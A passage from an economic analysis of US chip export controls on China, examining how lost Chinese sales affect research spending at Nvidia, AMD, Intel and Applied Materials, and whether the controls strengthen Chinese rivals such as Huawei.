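In the July quarter, Nvidia returned $26.0 billion to shareholders, more than the $21.3 billion its business generated after investment in equipment, and borrowed $24.9 billion. In the first half of its fiscal year, it spent $42.4 billion on shares in other companies, more than three times its research budget. By October these stakes were worth $109.7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026). Nvidia could have paid for another $1 billion of research without selling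 any chips to China.

The licensed chips Nvidia still sold in China brought in little by comparison, about $2.4 billion in the October quarter, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At its average margin, Nvidia earned about $1.8 billion on those sales before operating expenses, or one-sixteenth of what it returned to shareholders. Nvidia assumes no such sales in its forecast for the next quarter but still expects operating expenses to rise to about $11 billion, partly because the quarter has an extra week.

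Nvidia's ability to absorb lost sales depends on the boom, however. At October's margin, revenue of about $12 billion would have covered its operating expenses, so on paper it could have lost almost 90% of its sales before making a loss. But its supply contracts, other commitments and guarantees total $540 billion, according to Tom's Hardware. If American customers cut their orders sharply, Nvidia would have to meet those obligations with much less revenue. Chinese sales would then matter more to its research than they do today.

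When a company pays out this much, its managers presumably think shareholders would gain more from receiving the next dollar than from having it spent on research. More profit from China would not change that judgement, but a larger future market could, because each improvement in a chip would then earn more. Nvidia's accounts are therefore strong evidence against the argument that export controls leave less cash for research, but much weaker evidence about whether the controls reduce the incentive to do it. Research spending grew by 64% in a year with almost no Chinese sales, and nobody can observe how much it would have grown if Nvidia had expected to sell its best chips in China in 2029.

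Beijing has also limited imports, so even a good estimate of Nvidia's lost incentive to do research would not isolate the effect of American policy. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained only about 10,000 H200s, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

The two problems also need different remedies. A grant helps a company that can't afford a good project. If the government gave Nvidia the same grant with no conditions, most of it would probably go to shareholders. Crosignani and colleagues suggest combining export controls with policies that raise demand at home, which would give firms both a reason to do research and the money for it. So far, American AI companies have provided that demand for accelerators without much government help.

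### AMD, Intel and Applied Materials

Other American companies depend more on China and have fewer alternatives. The figures below come from their annual reports for 2024 or the nearest fiscal year. Sales to China include parts that go into products for other countries. This especially affects Intel's figure, because Chinese factories assemble and export laptops that use its processors.

| Company and fiscal year | Revenue | China's share of revenue | Research spending | Operating profit |
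|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, to January 2025 | $130.5 billion | 13% | $12.9 billion | $81.5 billion |
| Intel, 2024 | $53.1 billion | 29% | $16.5 billion | loss of $11.7 billion |
| Applied Materials, to October 2024 | $27.2 billion | 37% | $3.2 billion | $7.9 billion |
| AMD, 2024 | $25.8 billion | 24% | $6.5 billion | $1.9 billion |

Suppose each company had lost half of its Chinese sales that year and found no other buyers. At their average margins, Nvidia would have lost about 8% of its operating profit, Applied Materials about 30%, and AMD about 80%. Intel's loss would have grown by about $2.5 billion. The current controls don't threaten sales on this scale at most of these companies, because they don't restrict ordinary processors or much older equipment. But losing the same share of Chinese sales would put far more pressure on AMD's research than on Nvidia's.

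AMD has already had a smaller shock. In April 2025, its MI308, an accelerator adapted for China, became subject to the same licence requirement as the H20. AMD took a charge of about $800 million, over 40% of its 2024 operating profit, and expected to lose about $1.5 billion of sales that year. It nevertheless raised its research spending from about $1.7 billion in the first quarter of 2025 to about $2.1 billion in the third. AMD was trying to catch up with Nvidia in a market that was growing very quickly outside China, so it had strong reason not to cut engineering. Its operating profit also understated the cash it had available, because it was still writing off the cost of buying Xilinx.

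Intel did run short of money, and its research spending eventually fell. Its revenue dropped by a third between 2021 and 2024, from $79.0 billion to $53.1 billion, mainly because it lost ground to competitors and people bought fewer computers. Its research spending still rose over those three years, from $15.2 billion to $16.5 billion. Intel waited until August 2024 to announce that it would suspend its dividend and cut about 15% of its staff. In the first nine months of 2025, it spent about a sixth less on research than in the same period of 2024.

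Export controls were a minor cause of Intel's trouble, although in May 2024 the U.S. government withdrew licences that had let it sell laptop processors to Huawei. The case matters more because Intel's research cuts came years after its sales began to fall. A study that compared its research two years before and two years after the decline began would have found no damage. A weak company hit hard by export controls could also keep up its research for several years and then cut it suddenly.

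Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, warned in November 2022 that the new rules could reduce its fiscal 2023 sales by up to $2.5 billion. But Chinese manufacturers rushed to buy equipment for making older chips, which the rules mostly did not cover. The company's sales to China rose from about $7.3 billion in fiscal 2022 to $10.1 billion in fiscal 2024, and its research spending rose from $2.8 billion to $3.2 billion. So its research spending grew partly because its business in China was growing. If Schumacher counted toolmakers like this one among the firms that the 2022 rules affected, their research budgets can't show how losing sales to China would affect research spending.

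Applied Materials could pay for its research without much of its business in China, since it returned about $5 billion to shareholders in fiscal 2024, more than its research budget. The greater concern is its incentive to do that research. More than a third of its sales are in China, so it would lose a much larger part of its expected market than Nvidia if the United States also stopped it from selling equipment for older chips there. Its Japanese and European rivals could also take many of those orders, if their own governments allowed it, and spread the cost of their next machines over more customers.

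## Whether lost sales build up Chinese competitors

When an American company stops selling to China, its accounts record its own losses but not its Chinese rivals' gains. Even if Nvidia finds another buyer for every chip, its former Chinese customers still need accelerators, and some of them will buy from Huawei. Their money helps pay for Huawei's next design, and their programmers find faults in its chips and write software for them. Chinese factories also get more practice making chips. If Huawei's chips become good enough to export, Nvidia could lose customers in Brazil or Saudi Arabia years after it lost the ones in China.

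Lost sales can build up Nvidia's Chinese competitors even during a chip shortage. The shortage may itself help them, because foreign customers who can't get Nvidia's chips will try others, as computer makers short of memory have turned to the Chinese supplier CXMT.

### Design-out

In *Back & Forth 5*, Macchiavelli argues that controls cause design-out on a national scale. China replaces the American technology it can't buy, and the United States loses influence over a country that no longer depends on it. He points out that Huawei almost collapsed after the 2019 listing, then surprised the industry in 2023 with a phone containing advanced chips. But he acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence on how much of China's progress the controls caused.

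Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman of CSIS reply that China wanted to become self-sufficient long before the current controls. They cite the Made in China 2025 plan and the 14th Five-Year Plan. The Five-Year Plan is weaker evidence because it began in 2021, after the Huawei listing. But China was already spending heavily. Bonnet and colleagues report that the government's main chip fund had about $20 billion in its first phase and another $28 billion in its second, which began in 2019.

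Girishankar and Borman also argue that China's progress under the controls proves little unless it is compared with the progress China would have made without them. They think the controls have slowed China down. They add that the time gained is valuable only if the United States uses it to invest and innovate.

This is the right comparison, but it doesn't clearly favour the chip controls. Nvidia once had about 95% of the Chinese market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. Made in China 2025 had therefore led few companies to give up Nvidia's chips while they could still buy its best ones. Besides subsidies, Huawei needed customers, and the controls helped it find them.

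Controls on chipmaking equipment work in the opposite direction. Suppose Chinese companies want a million accelerators a year. If they can buy Nvidia's chips, they buy 900,000 of those and 100,000 Chinese ones. If they can't, they want a million Chinese chips, but if Chinese factories can make only 300,000 because they lack equipment, Chinese chip sales triple instead of growing tenfold. Full factories limit what Chinese chip firms gain, just as they limit what Nvidia loses. The Chinese chip firms can still raise their prices, however, and use the profit for research.

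In this example, blocking the equipment but not the chips would leave Chinese firms with the fewest sales. That is close to the policy ITIF prefers. It would also give Chinese AI companies far more computing power, which the chip controls are meant to prevent.

### The software that developers use

Huang worries more about programmers than factories. Most AI developers write for Nvidia's chips using CUDA, the company's programming platform. In his interview with Patel, Huang said that developers prefer a platform that already runs on many machines, because their code will then run almost anywhere. He said several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are in use.

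Huang said that China contributes more open models, which anyone can download and run, than any other country. He argued that if Chinese developers can't get Nvidia's chips, they will adapt their models to Huawei's, so the models that customers in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia download will run best on Chinese hardware. He said it would be "a horrible outcome for our nation" if DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company, released a model on Huawei's chips first.

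Patel was not convinced that developers are so hard to move, since Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Huang replied that this takes a lot of work and that customers in poorer countries want models that run well immediately. Patel also pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, but Chinese companies still learned to make cars and phones that compete with theirs. Huang thought computers were different, since a driver can easily change brands but a programmer has to rewrite code.

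How much this matters depends on the customer's size. Suppose it costs $20 million to adapt a company's software to another chip. An AI laboratory that spends $5 billion on accelerators would recover that cost if the other chip were 0.4% cheaper. A company that spends $10 million would not recover it even if the chips were free. According to Patel, five large cloud companies provide about 60% of Nvidia's revenue, and they can afford to write software for several kinds of chip. They also rent chips to many smaller customers who can't, so CUDA still influences which chips the cloud companies buy.

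Girishankar and Borman's reply to Macchiavelli applies here too. If the Chinese government would have pushed developers towards domestic chips anyway, the controls are responsible only for any additional switching. Until recently, many developers also stayed on CUDA because the controls allowed Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's chips in foreign data centres. The November 2026 rule restricts such rentals, which makes Huang's argument stronger than it was when he spoke to Patel in April.

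### How Chinese companies responded to earlier controls

Crosignani and colleagues, who found large losses for American suppliers, also studied the Chinese companies on the U.S. lists. These companies dropped American suppliers and added Chinese ones, so their total number of suppliers stayed about the same. Foreign firms that already supplied them earned more revenue after the listings, especially those in U.S.-allied countries. For example, ASML kept selling machines to Chinese customers for years before the Dutch government restricted those sales.

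The supplier counts don't measure quality. A listed company may have replaced a very good American chip with a mediocre Chinese one. But even a mediocre supplier can use the orders to improve.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, measured innovation more directly. They studied a 2007 U.S. rule that restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. A draft covered 77 product categories, but the government removed 18 before the rule took effect. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the removed ones.

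The affected firms' imports of restricted products from the United States fell by almost 90%, and their imports of those products from all countries fell by 55%. Compared with the other group, their research spending rose by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. They applied for more patents on both restricted and unrelated technologies. Private companies accounted for most of the increase.

Chinese suppliers of the restricted products also innovated more. Their patent applications in related technologies rose by 361%, though from a very low base. The average supplier went from about 0.02 such applications a year to 0.09.

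This is the best evidence that controls can increase Chinese innovation, because it compares affected firms with similar ones that escaped the rule. But a general boom in Chinese electronics could explain part of the difference, because electrical goods, including chips, were one of the two largest groups of restricted products, while the removed products were mostly machinery and instruments. When Liu and colleagues matched firms more closely by industry, size and past research, the rise in patents remained but the rise in research spending was no longer statistically significant.

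More research also doesn't mean the firms caught up. A company that has to reinvent a part it used to buy will spend more on research and may still have a worse product. The affected firms' sales fell by about 3% relative to the others, so they did not gain business overall. The study did not measure whether these firms took customers from American companies abroad.

Using monthly trade data up to August 2024, Bonnet and colleagues estimate that the recent chip controls raised exports of chipmaking equipment to China from six other economies by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year. When they adjust more strictly for changes in demand, the increase falls to about 37%. Exports from the EU rose by 139% and from Japan by 65%, while Taiwan's fell. American equipment exports to China did not change significantly, so foreign toolmakers did not simply take over existing American sales.

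Some of this was stockpiling. The Netherlands and Japan were preparing their own controls in 2023, so Chinese chipmakers had good reason to buy machines while they could. Orders may have weakened afterward, but the machines remain in use. Chinese chipmakers therefore had more foreign equipment than the American rules were intended to allow.

So far, Chinese firms seem to have sold their additional output in China, replacing imports rather than competing abroad. Bonnet and colleagues estimate that Chinese exports of the kinds of chips covered by the controls fell by about 18%. Chinese firms could compete more abroad once they have met more of the demand at home.

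### How many AI chips China makes

There is no reliable public count of Chinese accelerators. Huang told Patel that Huawei had just had a record year and had shipped "millions" of chips. He didn't say which chips he was counting, and he had reason to choose a high figure because he was arguing that China already had plenty of computing power.

Even if he was right, Huawei's output would be small compared with Nvidia's. Patel estimated that Huawei's 910C performs a third to half as well as Nvidia's H200, so two million 910Cs would match about 670,000 to one million H200s. In 8-bit arithmetic, that equals roughly 300,000 to 440,000 B200s, which belong to Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. In early 2026, customers were reportedly waiting for 3.6 million Blackwell chips.

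Huang answered that China can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, because it has abundant electricity and engineers who are good at linking chips together. That works better in China than abroad. A customer in a country with expensive electricity would have to buy two or three Huawei chips instead of one H200 and pay to run them all. Huawei would also have to supply those chips while Chinese companies still wanted more.

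Other Chinese designers, including Cambricon, also sell accelerators, but none had a chip that matched Nvidia's H200 by November 2026, according to CNA. The H200 was then two generations behind Nvidia's newest products. So Chinese firms are already strong competitors in China, where customers have few alternatives, but not yet in countries where Nvidia can sell its best chips.

### Beijing's own limits on Nvidia

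The Chinese government began turning away Nvidia's chips before the United States approved the H200. In September 2025, China's internet regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, which Nvidia had designed for China, and to cancel their orders, according to Quartz's *China is banning its tech firms from buying Nvidia's chips*. In July, when the United States reversed its ban on the H20, U.S. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the aim was to keep China "addicted" to American technology.

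When the United States approved H200 sales to China in December 2025, American officials seem to have hoped that the sales would slow China's efforts to replace Nvidia, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) reports that Chinese officials considered making companies buy a certain number of domestic chips with each H200. By July 2026, Chinese officials were reportedly willing to let companies buy a limited number of H200s to train AI models, but wanted them to use mainly Chinese chips to run the models. CNA reports that companies might be allowed to buy fewer than 200,000 H200s in total.

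That is less than a tenth of the two million H200s that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered, and less than a quarter of the chips the United States approved. At $27,000 each, 200,000 chips would bring in $5.4 billion, or about 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter. If the limit stayed in place, approving more H200s would not increase Nvidia's sales, and Huawei and its Chinese rivals would keep most of their customers.

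Nvidia would therefore regain fewer sales than it has lost since 2022 if the United States lifted its controls. But Beijing has refused only chips that were weakened or already old. The Trump administration never let Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips in China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Chinese companies clearly want them. In October 2026, sellers in China were asking more than 20 million yuan for a server with Blackwell chips, over three times the price of an H200 server. Beijing might find it harder to refuse chips that would give its AI companies a large advantage.

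Beijing's limits could also be partly a result of the controls. The United States blocked H20 sales, allowed them again and then demanded a share of the revenue, which gave Beijing good reason not to depend on the H200. This supports Macchiavelli's argument, but it also means that lifting the controls now wouldn't undo the harm, because Chinese officials would know that the next president could bring them back.

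### What the November 2026 rule does to Chinese designers

Until November 2026, some Chinese companies designed accelerators that competed with Nvidia's and had TSMC make them. TSMC could make a chip without an individual licence if it checked the design and found that its computing power and other features were below the American limits. A source told Reuters that some designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process the day before a new rule took effect, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs*.

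The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) largely closes this route. Foundries must now presume that advanced logic chips from Chinese designers are controlled data-centre chips. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the foundry generally needs a licence, wherever the chips are going, unless the designer is approved or authorised. The U.S. list of approved designers includes Nvidia, AMD and Apple but no company from mainland China.

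TSMC has told its staff to halt affected orders for processes of 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has an American licence. Chinese designers can generally still use its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, but not with HBM or advanced packaging. Samsung has reportedly suspended some shipments to Chinese customers too.

The halted orders free some capacity for other customers, though nobody has published how much. That capacity is for the 7-nanometre process, which is too old for Nvidia's latest chips. But TSMC can use some of the same tools for newer processes, so American designers may eventually get a few more wafers.

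The larger effect is probably on the Chinese designers. They can take their orders to SMIC, China's leading foundry, but SMIC needs the capacity to fill them. If Chinese factories can make 300,000 accelerators a year and TSMC was making another 100,000 for Chinese designers, total supply falls by a quarter when TSMC stops. The orders give SMIC more practice only if it has spare capacity or expands. Otherwise, the designers have to outbid Huawei for the wafers SMIC already makes.

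The same rule increases demand for Chinese accelerators by making it harder for Chinese companies to rent Nvidia's chips abroad. In the short run, Chinese chipmakers will probably sell fewer chips at higher prices. Over several years, the higher prices could pay for more factories if Chinese firms can get the equipment.

The rule also affects designers in friendly countries. Companies based in Israel can't qualify as authorised designers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so they face immediate disruption unless the U.S. government has already approved them. China's commerce ministry has promised countermeasures, The Vanguard USA reports, but has not said what they will be. If the countermeasures restricted American chip firms' remaining sales in China, those firms would lose revenue that the rule didn't affect.

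### Whether stronger rivals would reduce American research

A strong competitor can encourage or discourage research. Suppose Nvidia can develop a better accelerator for $4 billion. Whether the project is worthwhile depends on how much more Nvidia would earn with the new chip than with the old one.

| Competition | Profit with the old chip | Profit with the new chip | Gain from the new chip |
|---|---|---|---|
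| No close rival | $20 billion | $25 billion | $5 billion |
| Rival matches only the old chip | $8 billion | $16 billion | $8 billion |
| Rival soon matches both | $8 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |

If a rival can match only Nvidia's old chip, Nvidia has more reason to develop the new one, because it would lose most of its profit otherwise, but if the rival can quickly match both chips, developing the new one loses money. Nvidia earns less in both cases than it would without a close rival, so we can't tell from its total profit whether it will do more research.

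In a well-known study of the chip industry, *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (2011), Ronald Goettler and Brett Gordon modeled competition between the two makers of PC processors and simulated Intel without AMD. They estimated that processors would have improved 4.2% faster. An improvement of 50% a year, for example, would have become about 52%. But prices would have been higher, and consumers would have been worse off by $12 billion a year.

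Intel would have kept innovating without AMD because processors last for years. Once most people owned one, Intel could sell them another only if the new one was noticeably better. Without a rival, Intel could also have charged more for each improvement. The same reasoning applies to accelerators, which cloud companies can keep using for several years.

If Huawei affected Nvidia as AMD affected Intel, American research would fall slightly. The effect could be smaller because Nvidia already competes with AMD and with chips designed by Google and Amazon, whereas Intel's only rival was AMD. However, Huawei's research, unlike AMD's, is not American, so any increase in it would not make up for a fall in American research at Nvidia. American customers would also benefit less from the competition than PC buyers did, unless they bought Huawei's chips or Nvidia cut its prices in the U.S. as well as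 abroad.

While Nvidia has more orders than it can fill, a Huawei sale in another country mostly shortens Nvidia's backlog. If demand weakens, Nvidia would start losing sales to Huawei. Through the market-size effect, expecting those losses would reduce Nvidia's research as much as expecting to lose the same sales to a ban.

Competition in China gives Nvidia little reason to do more research as long as it can't sell its newest chips there. If Huawei catches up with the H200, Nvidia can't respond by offering Chinese customers Vera Rubin. It has to compete with an old chip or leave the market.
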